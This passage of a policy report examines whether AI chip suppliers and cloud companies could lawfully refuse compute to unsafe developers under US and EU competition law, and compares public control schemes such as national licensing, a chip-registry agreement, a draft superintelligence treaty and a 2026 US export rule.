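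Nvidia would also have to worry about angering Trump if it slowed AI on its own initiative. In November, he told an interviewer "I don't mind guardrails" but said he didn't want rules that would put the United States far behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. CBS News' *Trump says he spoke to Nvidia board* (2026) reported his later claim that he had spoken to Nvidia's board and "convinced them" to reinstate Huang.

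### What the China restrictions achieved

Government pressure can make a supplier refuse a whole class of buyers. Nvidia had long argued for access to the Chinese market, but the threat of penalties under the 2026 restrictions on renting compute to Chinese companies led it to stop shipments to four Southeast Asian countries.

The shortage made that easier. Two days before the new rule took effect, Nvidia forecast record revenue of about $130 billion for the following quarter while assuming no data-centre computing sales to China. Its objection to export controls makes more sense as a worry about later years, when it may need Chinese customers again but they may have switched to local chips.

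The restrictions probably did little to slow AI development overall. Chips that Nvidia couldn't send to Malaysia could go to customers elsewhere, and the company had no obligation to make fewer. The restrictions may have slowed Chinese developers, but their competitors could then get more compute.

The restrictions also did not reward safe practice. Suppliers had to find out whether a data centre's customers were Chinese, but not whether those customers tested their models or protected them from theft. A careful Chinese laboratory could lose access to chips while a careless American one could still buy them. Nvidia could choose to ask about safety practices, but it would risk offending some of its best customers, and no government was threatening to punish it for not asking.

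## Would the law let suppliers withhold chips for safety?

In the United States, a chip supplier acting alone could usually refuse to sell to an unsafe developer with little legal risk. If several suppliers agreed to refuse, they would probably break antitrust (competition) law, even if they were right about the danger. European law gives a dominant company less freedom to refuse on its own, but it offers more ways to defend an agreement that serves the public.

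Three hypothetical cases show how much depends on who refuses whom:

| Case | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A chip designer with most of the market refuses a developer that fails a safety audit | Usually lawful | Probably lawful for a new customer, riskier for an existing one |
| Several suppliers agree to refuse that developer | Probably unlawful | Unlawful unless the agreement meets strict conditions |
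| A cloud company that trains frontier models refuses a rival developer | Usually lawful, unless the cloud has monopoly power and gives up profit to hurt the rival | Depends on whether the cloud is dominant |

### One designer refuses a developer

The Sherman Act of 1890 contains the main American rules. Section 1 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and section 2 bans monopolising a market or trying to. A company acting alone can break only section 2.

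In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), prosecutors charged a soap maker that refused to sell to dealers who undercut its prices. The Supreme Court held that a manufacturer may announce its terms in advance and refuse to sell to anyone who doesn't follow them, provided it isn't trying to create or keep a monopoly. A chip designer could likewise publish an audit requirement and turn away developers that fail the audit.

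A designer with about 86% of the accelerator market would worry about the proviso on monopoly. But in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court gave even monopolists wide freedom to refuse to deal. A customer of a rival phone company had complained that Verizon was filling its rivals' orders badly to win their customers. The Court held that a monopolist generally has no duty to help its competitors, because forced sharing could discourage investment and would require judges to set prices and terms, a job they do poorly.

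The exceptions to this freedom mostly protect a supplier's competitors, and an AI developer is normally the chip designer's customer. But Nvidia owns stakes in several AI laboratories, so a developer it refused chips might claim that the audit was a way to help those laboratories.

The designer might also want to set conditions for the customers it does supply, such as requiring a cloud company to rent only to audited developers. Once the cloud company accepts, there is an agreement, so section 1 applies. In *Continental T.V. v. GTE Sylvania* (1977), a television maker allowed each retailer to sell only from approved locations. The Supreme Court ruled that judges should assess such limits under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Sylvania had only about 5% of the American market, so its customers could easily buy other brands. A court would examine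 a designer with an 86% share much more closely.

An audit that applied equally to every developer would be easier to defend than the power to approve individual tenants, which Nvidia reportedly sought in its AI Compute Partnership. A contract term that stopped cloud companies from buying rival chips would be even harder to defend, because it would exclude other chip designers without improving safety.

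In the European Union, Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans abuse of a dominant position. The European Commission adopted new guidelines on the article on 3 September 2026. Mondaq's *European Commission* explains that a lasting market share of 50% or more may be enough to show dominance. Refusal to supply has its own legal test, and a dominant company may justify its conduct as objectively necessary. According to Mondaq's *EU Commission’s Final Article 102 Guidelines On Unilateral Conduct*, the Commission can more easily prove harmful effects when a company is "ultra-dominant", as Nvidia might be.

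The EU's Court of Justice set a demanding test for compulsory supply in *Bronner* (1998), where a small newspaper wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery service. The rival had to supply it only if the service was indispensable, refusal would probably eliminate all competition from the newspaper, and the refusal had no objective justification. A developer that could rent Google's TPUs would struggle to meet this test. But the Court had been stricter with a supplier that cut off an existing customer. In *United Brands* (1978), a dominant banana supplier broke the law by refusing to supply a regular distributor that had promoted another brand.

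Courts may not accept safety as a justification for withholding chips. Hilti, a dominant maker of nail guns, tried to stop its customers from using other companies' nails, claiming they were dangerous. In 1991 the EU's lower court rejected that defence. Britain had product safety laws and authorities to enforce them, and the judges held that a dominant company should not act on its own initiative to eliminate products it considers dangerous.

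Hilti was blocking its own competitors and had not reported its concerns to the authorities. A chip designer would have a better case if it gained nothing from refusing to sell and had first reported the failed audit to a regulator. But the Commission's AI Office now supervises the most capable models, so a judge might still ask why the designer didn't leave the decision to that office.

### Several suppliers agree to refuse

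American law is much harsher on joint refusals, which lawyers call group boycotts. In the 1930s the Fashion Originators' Guild, a group of dress and textile makers, tried to stop other companies from copying its members' designs. Its 176 dress manufacturers refused to sell to shops that stocked copies, and more than 12,000 shops signed agreements to cooperate. The guild's own tribunals decided which dresses were copies.

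In 1941 the Supreme Court upheld an order against the boycott. It ruled that evidence of the harm from copying was irrelevant, because private companies could not combine to punish copying even if it were illegal. A group of chip suppliers with a private audit panel would look uncomfortably similar to that boycott.

*Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961) is an even closer precedent. The American Gas Association tested burners for safety and gave approved models a seal. Gas utilities refused to supply gas for burners without one. A manufacturer whose burner had failed claimed that the tests were arbitrary and that its competitors had influenced them. The Supreme Court allowed the claim to proceed as a group boycott. A developer that failed a chip suppliers' audit could make the same complaint, particularly if Google, Microsoft or Amazon had helped write the audit.

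The Supreme Court has since softened its rule on boycotts. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), it limited automatic condemnation mainly to boycotts by groups that have market power or control something their competitors need. Chip suppliers would meet both conditions.

Suppliers probably couldn't defend a boycott by arguing that it protected the public. The Supreme Court rejected a public safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred its roughly 69,000 members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners, resulting in unsafe buildings and bridges.

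The Court didn't decide whether the society was right about the danger. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the Sherman Act reflects Congress's judgement that competition improves goods and services as well as lowering prices. Buyers compare safety and quality along with cost, so they benefit from choosing among offers. Under the rule of reason, courts consider only how a restraint affects competition, and a defendant can't defend the restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Stevens wrote that judge-made exceptions for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute", so the society would have to take its case to Congress.

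His point about buyers may still apply to AI, even though most victims of a dangerous model would have had no say in buying it. People who cross a badly designed bridge didn't hire the engineer either, and the Court made no exception for them.

The ruling leaves room for safety work that improves a product or helps buyers choose. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* contrasts an agreement to slow development with one to jointly fund safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The law firm thinks a safety argument is unlikely to save an agreement that a court sees as a plain restriction on output. An agreement among chip makers to produce fewer chips would be very hard to describe as anything else.

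David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, is more optimistic. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence* reports his argument that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition. He relies on the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which permits a restriction that a legitimate joint project needs. His argument avoids the engineers' mistake because it treats safety as a benefit to the market. But suppliers would have to show that a disaster was likely enough and that refusing to sell chips to the developer was necessary to prevent it.

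Suppliers would face less legal risk if an independent auditor published its results and each supplier decided alone how to respond. Similar decisions don't by themselves prove an agreement. However, in *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients. When they acted alike, the Supreme Court accepted that they had agreed. Suppliers would therefore be wise not to urge one another to refuse a developer.

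### European exceptions for public aims

Article 101 of the EU treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, but exempts those that bring benefits, give consumers a fair share of them, go no further than necessary and leave some competition in place.

The Court of Justice has also allowed some restrictions that serve a public aim. In *Wouters* (2002) it let the Dutch bar forbid lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants, because the rule protected lawyers' independence. In *Meca-Medina* (2006) it applied the same reasoning to anti-doping rules in sport. But in *European Superleague* (2023) it ruled out this defence for agreements whose object is to restrict competition. A pact to cut chip output would probably fall into that category, though a shared safety standard might not.

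The Commission's 2023 guidance on sustainability agreements offers a possible model. It describes a "soft safe harbour" for companies that set a common standard, for example to use less packaging. The next table applies the safe harbour's conditions to a standard that chip suppliers might set for their customers.

| Condition | Would a chip suppliers' safety standard meet it? |
|---|---|
| The process is open and transparent | Yes, if small suppliers can take part |
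| Nobody has to join | Yes, but a refused developer can then go to suppliers that stay out |
| Members may set higher standards | Yes |
| Members exchange only the sensitive information they need | Difficult, if they compare customers |
| Everyone has fair access to the results | Yes, if outsiders can use the same audit |
| Prices don't rise much and quality doesn't fall much, or members have at most 20% of the market | Members would have far more than 20%, so it depends on prices and quality |

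Refusing one developer in a shortage wouldn't raise prices. Cutting output to slow AI development would, so the agreement would lose this protection.

Outside the safe harbour, the Commission can count benefits to society, but the people who gain must largely overlap with the customers the agreement harms. British guidance from 2023 is more generous to climate agreements because it counts benefits to all UK consumers. That approach would suit AI disasters, which could harm anyone, but the British authority wrote it for climate change. Mondaq's *New EU Guidelines On Abuse Of Dominance* reports that the Commission's new guidelines on dominance also accept sustainability benefits as a justification for the first time, but these guidelines, like the other texts, were not written with AI safety in mind.

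The Commission has also punished companies for agreeing to do too little. According to Clubic, it fined carmakers that had worked together on technology to reduce emissions about $1 billion for agreeing not to exceed the legal requirements. A standard agreed by chip suppliers would therefore have to be a minimum, with each supplier free to demand more.

Suppliers could face a claim in Europe even if they never made an agreement. Macfarlanes' *Presumptions Retained But Reframed* (2026) notes that a few large suppliers can be collectively dominant if they coordinate tacitly, though the European Commission has rarely brought such cases.

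### A cloud company refuses a rival

The leading American precedent in a rival developer's favor is *Aspen Skiing v. Aspen Highlands* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and for years it had sold a joint ticket with Highlands, the owner of the fourth. It then ended the arrangement and refused to sell Highlands its lift tickets even at full retail price. Highlands' market share fell from 20.5% to 11% in four years. The Supreme Court upheld $7.5 million in damages because the larger company had given up sales and customers' goodwill to weaken its rival and could offer no convincing business reason.

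In *Trinko*, the Court placed *Aspen* at or near the outer limit of liability. A cloud company would come closest to that limit if it had long rented chips to a rival laboratory, then cut it off and left the chips idle. In a shortage, other customers would take the chips, so the laboratory would struggle to show that the cloud company had sacrificed profit. The American test is therefore least useful against a false safety claim when cutting off the rival costs the cloud company nothing.

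The laboratory would also have to show that the cloud company had monopoly power, or a dangerous probability of gaining it. The three largest cloud companies together have 63% of the market, so no single one obviously qualifies. The laboratory might do better by defining the market as clusters big enough to train a frontier model. From 2027 it could also rely on a new Californian ban on monopolisation, which The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes as a separate basis for enforcement.

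In a related case, ChatGPT users sued Microsoft, alleging that the company had undermined OpenAI by making it use only Microsoft's cloud. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*, the judge dismissed the antitrust claim but would not send the users' other claims to arbitration.

European law has a closer precedent in *Commercial Solvents* (1974). The Court of Justice ruled that a dominant chemical company abused its position when it stopped selling a raw material to Zoja, an Italian manufacturer, because it wanted to make the finished drug itself. A dominant cloud company that cut off a laboratory to help its own models would run a serious risk of a similar ruling.

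The Commission considers dominance unlikely below a 40% share, but makes exceptions where customers depend on the company or where competitors lack capacity. Both could be true of cloud companies in a chip shortage, so a shortage may strengthen the laboratory's case in Europe while weakening it in the United States. The cloud company could best defend itself by proving that it held its own laboratory to the same standard.

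### Belfield and Hua's argument, and the inquiries since

In a 2022 Verfassungsblog essay, Belfield and Hua urged competition authorities to pay more attention to compute, partly because it is easier to measure than data or talent. They saw a role for all four branches of European competition law: merger control, abuse of dominance, collusion and state aid. The workshop version of the essay says remedies could include splitting a cloud company into two with similar numbers of data centres, or ordering a company to give its competitors access to chips.

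Compute is awkward to withhold because an authority that can count chips can detect an unfair refusal and order the company to supply them. Belfield and Hua thought that companies could lawfully agree on security features for AI chips if the agreement was well structured, but they didn't explain how.

The market has become much more concentrated since then. Belfield and Hua cited figures that put Nvidia's share of graphics processors at 20% and Intel's at 62%, including the basic graphics in ordinary computers. Nvidia's estimated share of AI accelerators is now 86%. Authorities have also become more active. In early 2024 Nvidia told investors that regulators in the EU, the United Kingdom and China had asked about its GPU sales and how it allocated supply. In January 2025 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could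 affect access to computing power.

The OECD notes that several authorities have opened investigations into AI chip designers, but it found no completed enforcement action over AI infrastructure. China's investigation of Nvidia matters most to a supplier that wants to refuse customers. When Nvidia bought Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, in 2020, Chinese regulators made it promise to supply customers on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. They later opened a case over possible breaches, and in September 2025 they announced a preliminary finding against Nvidia. If Nvidia refused a Chinese customer on safety grounds, it might have to show that the refusal was consistent with that promise.

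### Developers ask for permission to coordinate

Frontier developers have asked for relief from antitrust law. In an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would need government mediation or antitrust waivers. According to Holland & Knight, the measures he suggested companies might agree on include limits on training compute. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had earlier got a narrower exemption into a draft of the annual defence bill.

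David Sacks, a leader of President Trump's council of science advisers, replied the next day. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes his post: "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." Sacks argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier and could simply slow down. He added that they already had good commercial reasons to, since a cyberattack could expose them to huge product liability claims. *硅谷AI大厂踩刹车，英伟达和白宫先慌了* (艾小智, 2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, also mocked the plan as a cartel.

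Sacks is right that either company could lawfully slow down alone, but it might lose customers to the other or to Google, which he leaves out of his duopoly. An agreement would solve that problem. Chip suppliers face a similar problem because of leakage. Sacks's suspicion also has some basis, because an agreement on pace could protect the leaders from newcomers.

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow down. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint is based almost entirely on executives' public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that he knew coordination was legally risky. OpenAI's Sam Altman then said his company wouldn't wait for an exemption, which they present as proof of intent. They don't claim that the safety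 concerns are false. Chip suppliers that announced a joint policy could expect a similar lawsuit, with claims for triple damages.

Antitrust officials have been sceptical of an exemption but open to some cooperation. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern. He pointed to a 2014 policy statement that permits companies to share technical information about cyber threats. But that statement doesn't cover sensitive information about customers or output, which chip suppliers would need to discuss to refuse a buyer together.

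Companies also lack general guidance on working with competitors. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* says that the agencies withdrew their guidelines in December 2024 and, in February 2026, opened an inquiry into replacing them. That work was still in progress in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). One research group has proposed protecting joint research by companies with up to 25% of a market, but Nvidia's share is too large to qualify.

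Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it expects to challenge a specific plan. One expert warned that under *Professional Engineers*, agencies arguably can't weigh safety against competition at all. A letter also can't stop private plaintiffs from suing, although a court may find it persuasive.

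Chip suppliers could still ask for a letter about a narrow plan, such as a shared audit that left each company free to decide whom to supply. The letter would give them some protection without a new law, but it would not help them slow AI development as a whole.

### Could a government force a supplier to sell?

A supplier that could lawfully refuse a private developer might still have to sell to the government. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and fill them before other orders. A company that wilfully disobeys commits a crime. Defence contractors must pass the priority on to their own suppliers, so a developer with a military contract could use that priority to obtain the chips it needed for the work.

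Chips suit this power well because they are standard products. The rules let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't accept its regularly established terms of sale. A designer that had always required a safety audit might try to rely on this exception, although officials would probably argue that it covers only ordinary commercial terms. The president could control the distribution of chips across the civilian market only after finding that they were scarce and essential to national defence, which would not be difficult in 2026.

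In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened either to compel Anthropic under the act or to declare it a supply chain risk. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but the company wouldn't allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon that month instead of compelling it, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington left a related designation in place while it considered the case.

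The courts therefore never had to decide whether the act could force an AI company to drop its limits on use. The Pentagon could do without Anthropic because other laboratories were willing to supply it. Nvidia would be much harder to replace, so the Pentagon would have a stronger reason to compel Nvidia than to ban it.

Section 708 of the same act could make a joint refusal lawful. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies to meet a threat to national defence, and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Chip suppliers could in principle make such an agreement to keep accelerators from a dangerous developer, with officials supervising their meetings. But the president would have to find that a threat existed, and CNA reports that Trump has dismissed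 those calling for a slowdown as "negative forces".

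## Should private suppliers hold this power, and under what public control?

Most proposals for restricting AI chips leave the decision to governments and have suppliers carry it out. A supplier can stop a delivery quickly, but it has profits to protect and usually doesn't have to explain a refusal to the customer. Governments have their own interests too. A US licence rule that took effect in November 2026 requires suppliers to check who is renting compute, but it distinguishes between customers by nationality rather than by how safely they work.

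### Who should decide?

Barnett calls the concentrated chip supply chain a "governance asset" that governments should preserve, because they can watch a handful of factories more easily than hundreds. He would use export controls on chipmaking equipment to keep new factories out of countries unlikely to accept monitoring. He would also limit direct sales to small buyers and have them rent from large cloud companies instead, so that most chips stay in a few big data centres.

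The companies that benefit could use their power to resist regulation. Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, and lists their influence as one way governments could lose the ability to impose it. But he thinks that influence could be reversed, whereas chips spread around the world would be very hard to collect again. His argument therefore works only if governments act before the companies become too powerful to regulate.

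Vipra and Myers West argue that the concentration itself is harmful because it encourages cloud companies to release AI products before they are ready and leaves smaller developers dependent on a few large companies. They suggest separating cloud companies from both chip design and AI development, and requiring key suppliers to serve all customers on equal terms. They also want regulators to block harmful mergers, as the US Federal Trade Commission did when Nvidia tried to buy the chip designer Arm.

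A duty to serve everyone could force a supplier to serve a dangerous customer, but a law could instead require suppliers to serve, on equal terms, every developer that meets a public safety standard. Separating Google's cloud from its AI laboratory would also remove a motive for refusing to serve rival laboratories, without adding any chip factories. Barnett's aim conflicts with AI Now's mainly if governments try to create more chip makers.

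Nvidia favours wide access. Jensen Huang thinks export controls weaken China's dependence on American chips. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has compared selling China Nvidia's H200 chips to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO urges US to block AI chip sales to China*.

Early reactions to the November rule support part of each argument. In The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, the founder of a Chinese research firm expects severe short-term pressure on model training. But Tencent and Alibaba executives expect Chinese laboratories to rely more on domestic chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei chips. So restrictions may slow Chinese developers now but weaken American influence over them later. That influence helps safety only if someone is willing to use it, and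 Huang has shown little interest in doing so.

David Krueger, an AI researcher, would dismantle the supply chain altogether. Governments would buy out the companies that make advanced chips, pay owners to hand in the chips they have, and check one another's compliance. He hopes this would spare the world a choice between uncontrolled AI and mass surveillance, because there would be no advanced chips left to monitor. But people would lose much of the AI they already use. Barnett would let them keep running existing models, partly because a milder restriction would face less political opposition.

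Others object to any arrangement in which the industry restrains itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 Max as a warning. Boeing was under pressure to catch up with Airbus and hid the aircraft's limitations, and people died as a result.

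The best argument for letting suppliers hold this power is that governments may not act. President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A supplier doesn't need the president's agreement to turn down a suspicious order. This is a good reason to let suppliers refuse individual customers quickly, with a public body reviewing the decision afterwards, but it gives little reason to let them set the pace of AI development, because they would lose money by slowing it.

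### Who does what

The next table compares a supplier's own policy with four kinds of public control.

| Arrangement | Who sets the rule | Who checks | Who can stop supply | What a refused user can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier's own policy | The supplier | The supplier | The supplier | Try another supplier or sue |
| Checks required by national law | A national government | Cloud providers and outside auditors | Cloud providers or a regulator | Appeal, if the law provides for it |
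| Chips only for countries that regulate AI | Member states | An international agency | Exporting governments | Press its own government to adopt the rules |
| Draft treaty of November 2025 | A council led by the United States and China | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | Member governments | Press its own government to negotiate |
| US licence rule of November 2026 | The US government | Suppliers and data centres | The US government, or a cautious supplier | Rely on its data centre to apply for a licence |

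### Checks required by national law

Egan and Heim's proposal would oblige cloud providers to identify their largest customers, but knowing who a customer is reveals little about its safety practices. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a broader national system that could develop in stages:

1. The government sets a compute threshold, such as 10^26 operations.
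2. A developer planning a larger training run notifies the government and submits evidence that the run is acceptably safe. Regulators might eventually have to approve it.
3. Large data centres send auditors anonymised reports on chip use, and inspectors check the chips for tampering.
4. Regulators halt a run that breaks the rules and may penalise both the developer and the data centre.

If a developer rejects oversight, the government could also stop it from accumulating enough advanced chips for such a run. Chip suppliers would then enforce a public decision.

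This arrangement ties access to safe practice more closely than the others in the table, because access depends on the developer's own conduct. It would slow the whole frontier only if regulators set a standard that few developers could meet. Security rules might do this by accident. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. Stopping criminal gangs or disloyal employees requires that level.

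A public standard gives suppliers less room to abuse their power, but a cloud company could still interpret it harshly when judging a rival. Outside auditors would make this harder, especially if they also inspected the company's own laboratory.

Providers that fear penalties may also refuse innocent customers, as Nvidia's reported halt in Southeast Asia suggests. Lawmakers could counter this by requiring providers to give written reasons for each refusal and the regulator to review it quickly. A court ruling that takes a year would come too late for a developer, because its competitors would have trained new models by then.

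### Chips only for countries that regulate AI

Belfield would extend the national system abroad through a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An International AI Agency would monitor how well countries regulate frontier AI, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear programmes. Only countries that met its standards could import the most advanced chips.

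The agreement would begin by giving each chip a unique identifier and creating a central registry. Auditors would trace chips from owner to owner and inspect a random sample. Later chips could have built-in security features. The agency would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, which would give countries without chip industries a reason to join.

Belfield argues that chips may be easier to control than nuclear goods. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. He expects the institutions to take years or decades to build, and admits that the case for them would weaken if developers learned to train frontier models with much less compute or across many small sites.

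The agreement would be fairer than today's export controls in one respect, because a country could qualify by changing its laws, whatever its relations with Washington. But it would still judge countries rather than developers. A careful laboratory would lose access if its government failed to regulate, and could do little except lobby that government. A reckless one in an approved country could keep buying chips until regulators there intervened.

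Suppliers would have little opportunity for abuse because they wouldn't choose the approved countries. The exporting governments would have more. If the United States stopped regulating its own developers, it is hard to imagine the other members cutting off the country whose export laws support the whole scheme, as they would have to do.

### A treaty that puts chips under supervision

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Superintelligence here means AI much more capable than humans at every mental task. The treaty proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its governing Executive Council. Other powerful states could join later.

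The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Coalition authorities would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24, while smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ban would start at a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold that Belfield uses. DeepSeek R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the treaty would prohibit another training run of that size.

Intelligence agencies and police would use sales records, power consumption and whistleblowers to look for existing chips. The coalition would track new chips from the factory and ban groups of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the monitored chips, although monitoring devices in the hardware might later replace some inspections.

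A simple calculation shows why the limit is so low. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 16 of them would reach the banned level in:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years

One such cluster could do 10^22 operations, the level at which a run needs approval, in about 18 days. A group that secretly linked 100 of them could reach the banned level in the same time, if the clusters worked as efficiently together as apart. The treaty would therefore restrict research that makes its limits easier to evade, as well as research that advances AI towards superintelligence.

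If the treaty worked, it would slow frontier development more than any other arrangement here. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone could gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A US-China pact without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years.

They admit that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist. They also list its drawbacks, which include lost benefits from AI, the end of America's technological lead, leaks of sensitive information and some risk of authoritarian abuse. They accept them because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. Someone who thinks the chance is far smaller would have much less reason to agree.

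Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might undermine the treaty by stockpiling chips before it took effect, and that many would be reluctant to let inspectors into military data centres.

The draft would leave suppliers almost no discretion to abuse but give the two leading governments a great deal. It keeps the council small so that the rules can be changed quickly. A developer in Brazil or India that wanted a higher limit would have to persuade its own government to raise the matter with Washington and Beijing.

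### The US licence rule of November 2026

The US government already makes suppliers help control who can use compute. Since 19 November 2026, a data centre abroad has needed a licence to provide more computing power than about 750 H100s provide to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or one of 21 other countries. BIS, the US export control agency, decides applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

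Suppliers do much of the checking. If a data centre won't share information about its customers, the government presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. The rule also covers customers that train models on behalf of Chinese companies. WilmerHale notes that a data centre operator can be liable even if it had no part in importing the chips.

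The rule also requires TSMC and other chip manufacturers to get a licence before shipping certain advanced chips, unless the chips' designer has approved or authorised status. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), designers based in Israel can't qualify as authorised, so those without prior approval face immediate disruption. A government could use the same power to make TSMC refuse a designer for safety reasons.

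BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the legal authority for the whole rule, since Congress hadn't passed a bill, supported by the agency, to extend its powers over remote access. An affected company might be able to raise that question in court.

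The 90-day deadline for data centres that already serve the restricted companies falls on 17 February 2027. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January, but an operator may have to drop a customer before BIS changes anything in response.

Malaysia has struggled to work out whom the rule affects. In The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), the trade minister admits that his ministry doesn't yet have details of data center operators' Chinese customers and is still seeking clarification from Washington. An analyst adds that most operators have confidentiality agreements with their clients. Operators that rent out only space and power may not know who ultimately uses the chips.

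Investors have become more cautious. A property consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) says capital remains in Johor, Malaysia's main data centre region, but has become "more selective". American companies may gain because they don't need a licence to receive chips in Malaysia and four other countries if their suppliers report the shipments every month. Analysts in The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) expect demand to shift towards American customers and operators without links to China.

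The rule does little to improve AI safety, because it treats careful and careless developers alike. A Chinese developer depends on its data centre's operator to apply for the licence, and the operator may prefer to find another customer. The rule also strengthens some of the firms best placed to misuse control over compute, because it favours American cloud companies abroad.

But a data centre doesn't need the licence if it provides computing power only for systems that recommend products or content, and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Systems that generate new content don't qualify. A safety rule could likewise exempt low-risk uses, although someone would have to verify those uses.

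The government also gave up a policy that could have rewarded data centres for good security. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the new rule formally withdraws, offered approved status to data centres that met conditions on access and security, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The Diffusion Rule also limited how many chips some of them could receive in each country. The government never enforced it, so nobody knows how well those conditions would have worked.

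### What the companies have proposed

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for a slowdown and proposed a three-step plan. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, each frontier company would first admit independent evaluators, companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, and governments would finally seek a global arrangement.

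Chip restrictions are meant to keep China from overtaking the companies that slow down. Amodei asked the US not to sell powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling and remote access to data centres abroad. The November rule, issued two months later, included part of what he asked for.

The restrictions could also make the last step of the plan harder. According to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), China's commerce ministry attacked the essay. The state-run *Global Times* described the plan as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. China has little reason to join a pact that first denies it chips, unless the pact offers a way to regain access, as Belfield's agreement would.

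Amodei published more detailed principles for legislation on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists risk assessments before training, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, and possibly a 60-to-90-day wait before a powerful model could help build its successor. These measures would bind developers directly and give chip suppliers no special role. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban superintelligent AI instead, but Amodei considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable.

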